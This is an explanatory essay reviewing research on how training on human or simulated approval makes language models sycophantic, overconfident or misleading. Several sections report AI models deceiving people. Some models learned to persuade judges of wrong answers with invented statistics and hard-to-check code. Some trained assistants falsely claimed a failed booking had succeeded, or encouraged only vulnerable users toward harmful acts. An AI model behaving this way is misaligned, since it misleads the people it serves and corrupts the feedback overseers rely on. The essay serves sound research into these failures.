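This gives some support to Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when users rate answers to their own prompts. But the collections also differ in topics, instructions to raters and the models that wrote the answers, and these differences could also explain the result.

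Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between persuasive defences of misconceptions and corrections that explained the error. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers had ranked 266 misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true, from easy ones such as "vaccines are dangerous" to hard ones such as the belief that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker. Each defence was the one a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers compared each pair and were not allowed to look anything up.

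The experiment may overstate the problem, because it used the most persuasive of thousands of attempts to deceive, and an ordinary assistant's answer is not selected that way. It may also understate the problem, because the crowdworkers were not the people who held the misconception. Some of the hard items are debatable, such as the claim that evidence strongly suggests kindergarten is crucial for children's development. The researchers acknowledge that a few of the claims they treated as misconceptions may be true.

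The reward model for Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the defence higher 45% of the time. When the correction was only a short sentence such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the defence higher 95% of the time. A true answer apparently needs an explanation to regularly outscore a well-written false one.

The researchers then used this reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from a model they had told to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%, the share of cases where none of the answers was truthful. So on about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model scored a false answer above an available truthful one.

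### Do raters have stable preferences?

Preference training treats each choice as evidence of a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* by finding people who had judged the same thing more than once. One PRISM participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, got the same polite greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, and in about a fifth of them the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

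They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. When two prompts meant the same thing, annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical wording.

Random inconsistency makes a preference look weaker but doesn't reverse it. Suppose raters would choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, but they make a third of their choices at random. They will then choose it 70% of the time, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers will shrink from 1.39 to 0.85. With enough ratings, the model can still learn which answer is better.

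But inconsistency in PluriHarms wasn't purely random. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This pattern may partly arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Inconsistent raters might also rely more on tone or length, because people with no opinion still have to choose, but the researchers didn't test this.

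*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters remember what they chose. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on the next page. On a fifth of the trials, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

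Psychologists call this choice blindness. It suggests that developers can't find out whether tone or length swayed raters just by asking them. In PRISM, too, participants' stated reasons for preferring an answer reflected their impressions of it more closely than its measurable features. Choice blindness doesn't by itself put wrong labels into training data, since the swap came after the choice and an ordinary rating task would have recorded the original choice.

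Wu also trained reward models after randomly reversing some of the raters' choices. Reversing 10% of them lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer might not notice. As the share of reversed choices rose, the model's scores depended more on length, and the correlation between the two increased from 0.16 with the original choices to 0.39 with half of them reversed.

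Reversing raters' choices half the time removes any information about what they like, so the model's bias towards long answers must have come from something other than their preferences. A reward model's bias towards long answers is therefore weak evidence that its raters preferred them.

### When manner is a good guide to quality

Raters who can't check an answer have to judge it by other features, and length, structure and confidence often do indicate quality. *Relying on the Unreliable* also tested nine language models on four-option questions, mostly with prompts that encouraged them to express their certainty or explain their reasoning. The models were right 53% of the time when they sounded certain and 32% when they sounded doubtful.

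Suppose a rater sees one answer that sounds certain and one that sounds doubtful, with these chances of being right, independently of each other. If only one is right, it will be the certain one about 71% of the time, so a rater who knows nothing about the subject would do well to choose the certain one.

Hosking and colleagues instead found the fewest errors in the cautious answers. This is probably because the researchers told the model what tone to use, so its tone no longer reflected how likely its answers were to be correct. Without such instructions, a model's answers can at least sometimes sound doubtful because they are more likely to be wrong.

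Preference training is more like the instruction, because it can make a model sound more confident without adding to its knowledge. So even if raters reasonably guess that a confident answer is more likely to be right, rewarding confidence can make it a less reliable sign of accuracy.

To measure how much raters reward manner itself, researchers need to change the manner and keep the content the same, as the experiments on voice pitch did. They could rewrite an answer in an assured and a hesitant tone, or pad it without adding information, and have someone else check that the facts stayed the same. Ghafouri and colleagues showed that this is practical by producing more and less assertive versions of the same explanations for a survey, although they asked people how assertive the versions sounded rather than which was better. With existing ratings, researchers can partly separate manner from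 content by adjusting statistically for length, but this treats padding and useful detail the same way.

Rewriting answers in a different tone shows whether tone affects ratings. A study that used right and wrong answers, each in an assured and a hesitant version, could also show whether tone affects ratings more than correctness does. Giving half of the raters an answer key would then show whether people pay less attention to tone when they can check the facts.

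## Does training on approval make models convincing without making them right?

Raters miss errors in confident answers, and reward models sometimes score a well-written false answer above a true one. To learn how training on such judgments changes a model, researchers have to test it on tasks with known answers, both before and after training. They have done this for reading and programming, and have run related experiments on simulated users, simulated voters and real political conversations.

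### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

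The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model, trained to imitate the judgments of people who had rated similar answers and arguments in an earlier study. The other came from a general reward model, trained to imitate the choices of Chatbot Arena's users. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. The correlation between people's verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49.

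New judges then evaluated answers the models gave before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the whole story. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts, whereas the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers were paid a flat fee.

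| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers judges approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely changed. With the general reward, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, according to figures in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). False positives, or wrong answers that judges accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, according to the paper's abstract. That is a relative increase of 50 to 62%. The comparison uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. After the model was trained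 with the task-specific reward, judges were less accurate than they would have been by guessing at random.

The judges don't seem to have become careless. They used the full three minutes to check reading-comprehension answers in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for at least 71% of judges in each case, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

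On one question about academic publishing, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Before training, the flaws in the model's arguments were easier to spot. In some, the model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

A program can look right even though it has no warmth or tone of voice. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so judges relied on their few tests instead of working through the logic.

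As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy went up, and judges' false-positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

### The missing stories

The reading results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models were never given the stories. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could not check the argument against the text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* leaves the story out of its list of training inputs but never discusses the omission.

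The model in training didn't have the whole story either, because the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86 to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Always choosing the same letter is right about half the time, regardless of the story.

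The lack of improvement in accuracy means less than it seems to, because the model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Making the argument sound better was nearly the only way to get a higher reward.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. Llama 2 can't process inputs that long, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and wrote a new prompt for the reward model that marked which quotations matched the story. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

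So many changes at once make it hard to tell which one mattered. Another experiment used the newer model and the new prompts but, as in the original experiment, gave the model shortened stories and the reward model no stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement must have depended on the full text. But accuracy no longer fell during training, so the small decline in the original experiment depended on the older model or its prompts.

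Chandna and colleagues say that "reward hacking" disappeared in this last test, meaning that the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Their definition excludes a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, which is roughly what the original study reported. Only human judges could show whether this still happened, and the re-examination used none.

The lack of human judges also limits what we can conclude from the 72%. The remaining 28% of answers may have become more convincing too, since a model can become more accurate while its errors become more persuasive, as in the earlier worked example.

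The re-examination retrained a model in only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model had the same missing stories, so the same objection applies to its results. The programming experiment had milder flaws. Its training setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this training, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, although it depends on ten judges.

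The version of the re-examination posted online in December 2025 includes a reply from the original authors. They say they built flaws into the rewards to imitate flawed human supervision, but never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving people. They say they withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. They add that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs, so shortened texts are realistic.

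The point about hurried raters is reasonable, because one of these stories takes about a quarter of an hour to read and even the judges who had the text had only three minutes. But a rater can at least look up a quotation, which the reward model could not. The defence of the shortened stories is weaker, because a model that has never received the relevant page can't learn to answer correctly, however good its judge. Chandna and colleagues dispute how much this experiment shows about ordinary training on annotators' choices, but they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

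### Uninformed judges and partial checks

The original experiment and the repaired one both fit the prediction that accuracy rises when judges can check answers. A reward model without the story is much like a voter who has seen the candidates on television but knows little about them. Its scores can reflect how plausible an argument sounds but can barely reflect whether it is correct, so training makes plausible arguments more common while accuracy stays about the same. With the story, the scores can favour correct answers, and accuracy can rise.

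The fit is imperfect because the repair gave the story to both the judge and the model. Some of the improvement may have come from the model having the text rather than from the judge being able to check it. A cleaner test would give the model the full story in both conditions and vary only whether the judge had it.

Programming complicates the prediction, since the judges could check the programs by running them. After the model was trained, they still accepted nearly half of its wrong programs, because a few simple tests catch only some errors. Training on the two easiest tests favoured programs that passed easy tests, and the judges' own tests were easy too. Training on an incomplete check can therefore make matters worse, by removing the errors that would have alerted a judge and leaving those the judge is unlikely to find.

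Accuracy should therefore improve when raters check the things that make an answer correct, but those aren't always the easiest things to check. A rater who checks only a citation in a medical answer will reward models for getting citations right, even if the dose is wrong.

### When users rate their own conversations

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the judges were trying to find the correct answer. Ordinary users may want something else, such as permission to do what they are already tempted to do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users of this kind. (Carroll is also one of the authors of the re-examination.)

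The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the assistant's replies. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated, then collected new conversations with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one of the four settings, a booking service, a user asks for a restaurant table, but the reservation system returns an error that only the assistant receives. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of booking. The user would discover the truth on arriving at the restaurant, long after giving the rating, which is the same timing problem as in the models of pandering.

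In the other settings, the assistant gave personal advice or talked about politics. In one example from the 2025 conference version of the paper, a transplant patient is thinking of skipping a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection, and the trained assistant suggests that missing one dose won't make much difference. Trained assistants also agreed with extreme political opinions and encouraged users who wanted to take drugs.

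Every simulated user in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. For conversations resembling therapy, Williams and colleagues therefore split the users into two groups. One group rewarded the assistant for encouraging a harmful impulse, and the other rewarded it for sound advice. The assistant also received a short description of each user, which differed between the groups. For example, users who could be manipulated might seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

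Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the trained assistant encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and gave the rest appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the groups differed in ways other than whether their descriptions called them gullible.

The other 98% would outvote this small minority if the assistant had to give everyone the same answer, but training adjusts the answer to each prompt. A prompt that contains clues about the user can therefore lead to an answer that suits that kind of user, and the majority's ratings then have little effect on how the assistant treats the minority. A candidate could do something similar by making a different private promise to every voter. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer.

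This also makes the problem hard to measure. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after training. When only 2% of users could be manipulated, the scores did not differ from the original model's. A low average sycophancy score therefore doesn't rule out serious sycophancy towards a few people.

The researchers tried two remedies during training. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when these made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking service, this filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

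The users in these experiments were all simulated, and the researchers designed their feedback to be exploitable. The researchers acknowledge that some of it was unrealistic. In the setting where users asked whether to do something risky, for instance, those who went ahead always enjoyed it. The experiments show what training can do with exploitable feedback, but not how much of it real users give.

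### Winning simulated votes

The experiment closest to an election is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write campaign statements from the biographies of real congressional candidates. In separate experiments, it trained the same models to write sales pitches and social media posts.

The voters were GPT-4o-mini, a language model, playing 20 characters. They compared two statements for the same candidate, gave their thoughts and chose one. The simpler training method fine-tuned the model on the statement that most voters preferred. The other method also trained it to predict the voters' thoughts. The researchers then compared statements from the trained and untrained models for a different set of candidates. GPT-4o checked each statement for disinformation and populist rhetoric, such as presenting an opponent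 as an enemy of the people.

| Model and training method | Simulated votes against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation | Statements with populist rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred statements | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, with voters' thoughts | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, preferred statements | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
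| Llama, with voters' thoughts | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

In the paper's abstract, a 4.9% gain in vote share is paired with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain is Llama's and the two increases are Qwen's. When Llama gained those 4.9 points, its disinformation rose by 26% and its populist rhetoric by 8.5%, both relative to a fairly low starting point.

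Disinformation rose by only 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. If each of the 1,024 test candidates had one statement, that is about 14 more statements with disinformation for Llama and 13 to 16 more for Qwen. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in a single comparison. All four comparisons showed an increase, which makes chance less likely, but they are not independent because they share the same candidates and only two starting models.

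Like the reward model without the story, the simulated voters had nothing to check the statements against, because they read what the model had written but not the biography it was based on. They could reward a stirring claim about a candidate's record but had no way to tell if it was false. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but they were rewarded only for winning the simulated votes.

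The voters were simulated by a language model, whose choices may differ from people's, so the results don't show that real voters reward disinformation. El and Zou tested people only in the sales task, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. They were choosing what to buy, so the result offers little support for the election figures.

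Training a model to win an audience didn't always make it less truthful. Training Llama to write more popular social media posts reduced disinformation from 7.8% of posts to between 5.5% and 6.6%, but Qwen's disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. The covariance formula allows both outcomes, depending on whether the false posts are more or less appealing than the true ones.

### Training to persuade

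Training for persuasion differs from training for approval. A flattering answer can earn a high rating without changing the user's opinions, and an argument can change the mind of someone who disliked hearing it. The two goals conflict when a user is wrong, since users may approve of a model that agrees with them, but the model has to disagree to change their minds. The goals coincide when raters have to decide whether an answer is correct, as Wen and colleagues' judges did, because a rater who is persuaded that the answer is correct will also approve it.

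*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement with that position before and after. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in opinion, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group. They also used language models to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, the automated accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

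In one experiment, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the researchers used the one with the highest predicted effect, which is best-of-$N$ selection with opinion change as the reward. They also fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The first two rows of the table give the results for two Llama models, and the last row compares two versions of GPT-4o.

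| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Selecting for persuasion made the Llama models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Copying successful conversations made them more accurate but not clearly more persuasive. The largest changes came between the two versions of GPT-4o, which seem to differ mainly in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage. OpenAI hasn't published enough about that training to show whether people's preferences caused the changes.

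Instructions had a similar effect. Of the eight prompting strategies in the study, the most persuasive was to tell the model to focus on facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78% with other prompts.

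Models were most persuasive when their arguments looked substantive. Strategies based on the listener's moral values or on sympathetic questions about their experience did worse than the basic prompt. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Similarly, raters tend to consider longer answers more informative.

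False claims seem to have been a by-product of this strategy rather than the reason it worked. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive either. Perhaps models make more mistakes when they have to produce many specific facts, because they have to go beyond the ones they can produce most reliably.

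The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. The average in the study was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. A listener would hear six or seven false claims instead of about one, but also more than 15 accurate claims instead of about five. The listener would probably have no easy way to tell the true claims from the false ones.

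These models had to argue for an assigned side, whereas an assistant in ordinary use is supposed to give the best answer it can. The loss of accuracy may be smaller when a model can choose which side to defend. But if raters reward answers with many specific claims, as the persuaded participants in effect did, preference training could produce the same kind of error without anyone intending to persuade.

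## Does preference training explain how released models behave?

In the experiments on approval, researchers knew what the model was rewarded for because they chose the reward. Nobody outside the developer knows this about a released model, because developers combine several kinds of training and publish few details. A model that flatters its users may have learned to do so from their ratings or from web text, or its developer may have wanted a friendly product. The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because OpenAI described what it had changed and what went wrong.

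### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes each change looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company doesn't say what the main signal measured.

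Some invented numbers show how a shift in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put it 0.8 points above. With those scores fixed, the flattering answer ends up 0.11 points behind if user ratings make up 30% of the total reward, and 0.15 points ahead if they make up 50%. At $\beta = 5$, a model that starts out flattering half the time would end up flattering 37% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second.

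OpenAI's checks before release mostly went well. The model did well on offline tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. But the testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

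The user trial was a poor check for excessive agreeableness. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people use the model. If users' ratings had helped make the model more agreeable, it was likely to do well in a trial that counted the same kind of ratings.

After the release, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

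This fits the prediction that models become more agreeable when users rate their own conversations. It also fits the models of pandering, since users give their thumbs-up straight away. The evidence is better than a comparison between different companies' models would be, because OpenAI compared two versions of one model.

But this account is still one company's explanation of its own mistake. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It hasn't published the obvious test of training the same update without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappears. Memory may have contributed too, since OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases. The account is also mixed evidence about preference training in general. If the main signal came partly from raters, their judgments were restraining sycophancy until users' judgments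 outweighed them.

### What a warmer manner costs

Warmth is less obviously a fault than flattery, and many users want it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training models to be warm makes them less accurate. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. The instructions, given in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to use caring language, reassurance and an informal style, and to validate the user's feelings. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies.

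The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse cases.)

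The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. These models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in error rates ranging from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. The warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for that reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0, so length doesn't explain them either.

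The warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

The experiment shows that warmth can make a model less accurate, but it doesn't show that preference training made any released model warm. The models learned by imitating warm text that the researchers had requested, with no rater comparing answers and no reward model scoring them. To attribute such errors to preference training, one would also need to show that raters' choices made a model warmer, and that warmth acquired this way also reduces accuracy.

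It is also unclear why the models linked warmth with being wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model could learn the link from human conversation. They also suggest that raters may reward warmth over correctness, in which case earlier preference training could have taught it. All five models had already been trained as assistants, so repeating the experiment on models trained only on ordinary text would help to separate the two explanations. If those models made just as many extra mistakes, the link couldn't have come from raters. The rewriting instructions may also have contributed, because a model that learns to validate feelings may go on to validate beliefs.

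### Guessing varies from 4% to 59%

If preference training made every model overconfident, current models should all rarely admit that they don't know an answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests this with 3,000 factual questions. The guessing rate in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of questions a model answered wrongly as a share of those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

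| Model | Guessing rate | When reported | Question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | Late 2025 | Original |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | Late 2025 | Original |
| Grok 4 | 64% | Late 2025 | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | September 2026 | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | September 2026 | Original |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 | Revised |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 | Revised |
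| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 | Revised |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 | Revised |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 | Revised |

The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Claude's rate comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The 2025 rates come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the September rates come from Artificial Analysis' report on GPT-6 Astra (2026). In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so rates from before and after aren't strictly comparable, and we can't tell whether OpenAI's models became more prone to guessing between September and November. But removing easy questions probably doesn't explain why Google's rate fell from 88% to 11% or less, because questions that a model answers correctly don't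 count towards its rate.

Differences in knowledge don't explain the spread either. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Based on these scores and the guessing rates, Carbon gets about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Claude is much more likely than Carbon to give a wrong answer instead of declining, even though it gets more questions right.

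All these models have presumably had some preference training, so it can't push every model towards guessing with the same force. The covariance formula doesn't imply that it would, because base policies and other rewards differ. The spread is therefore evidence against the claim that preference training inevitably makes models overconfident. It isn't evidence against the claim that raters push models in that direction, because Google may have done more to counteract that pressure.

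The guessing rate also doesn't measure tone. A model could guess while warning that it is guessing, or give only correct answers in a very confident tone. Since raters seem to penalise expressions of doubt, a survey of how current models word their answers would test the prediction about assertiveness more directly.

### Sycophancy before preference training

A trait can't have come from preference training if the model already had it. Perez and colleagues tested this for sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave Anthropic's models questions from users whose self-descriptions suggested their views, and checked whether the answers matched those views. Large models were sycophantic before any RLHF, and RLHF hardly changed this. The researchers explained that the internet contains many conversations between people who agree with each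 other. They added that RLHF did not remove the sycophancy and might encourage it.

Later results were mixed. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that large versions of Google's PaLM were sycophantic before any assistant training and became more so after training on example answers, which involved no reinforcement learning. But when the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's models, the base models weren't sycophantic. Some of the fine-tuned models were, both with and without reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning and that some kinds of sycophancy increased during it.

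Raters may have influenced even the models trained without reinforcement learning. One of the sycophantic OpenAI models had learned partly by imitating answers that raters had given top marks. That is a milder form of preference training, and it could also pass the raters' biases on to the model.

These studies suggest that models often learn some sycophancy in pretraining and sometimes more in later training. A developer can measure how much each stage adds by running the same test on one model before and after it. If raters are responsible, sycophancy should jump when training on their choices begins, and the jump should shrink if the developer removes the comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer. If sycophancy is already high before that training and stays level, the raters have at most failed to remove it.

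The test is harder to interpret with recent models. Since about 2023, the web has contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT. If preference training made ChatGPT sycophantic, a newer model could learn sycophancy from ChatGPT's conversations before anyone has rated its own answers. Its sycophancy would then appear to come from pretraining, even though earlier raters had caused it. The studies from 2022 and 2023 mostly avoid this problem.

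### Scoring that favours a guess

Models may also guess for a reason unrelated to raters' preferences. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can only narrow each of 1,000 questions down to four equally likely answers. It would score about 250 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same argument for penalising wrong answers when it introduced its own test.

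If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess gains $p - c(1-p)$ points on average. Guessing therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, unless wrong answers are penalized. If a wrong answer loses one point, as in the firm's net score, the model needs a better than even chance of being right for guessing to help.

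Artificial Analysis also ranks models by an overall index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the index and a low guessing rate for 5%. These weights can discourage guessing, even though accuracy counts for more. Suppose a model gets 1,800 of the 3,000 questions right and guesses wrongly on 120 of the other 1,200. One more correct answer raises its index by about 0.003 points, while one more wrong answer lowers it by about 0.004, because the guessing rate is calculated over only the 1,200 questions it didn't get right. This model should therefore expect to gain from a guess only if the guess has at least a 59% chance of being right.

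Developers may be responding to this. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high place in the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Google's guessing rate fell after Artificial Analysis began publishing such figures, but Google could have had other reasons to reduce it.

Raters could also cause models to guess, because they mark refusals down more heavily than factual errors. A high guessing rate therefore doesn't show whether the cause is test scoring or raters' preferences. One test is to change only the penalty for wrong answers and keep the raters' comparisons the same. If scoring is the cause, guessing should fall. Another is to look at open-ended tasks such as career advice, which have no answer key. If a model sounds sure there, it more likely learned to do so from raters than from test scores.

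### Automatic checkers

Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. If the checker gives no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", the model has an incentive to guess, as in an exam without penalties for wrong answers. This incentive may be stronger than the one created by published tests, because training adjusts the model directly towards the reward, while a published test only influences which version a developer prefers. This kind of training can also affect agreement, as it did in Soubki and colleagues' experiment with arithmetic hints.

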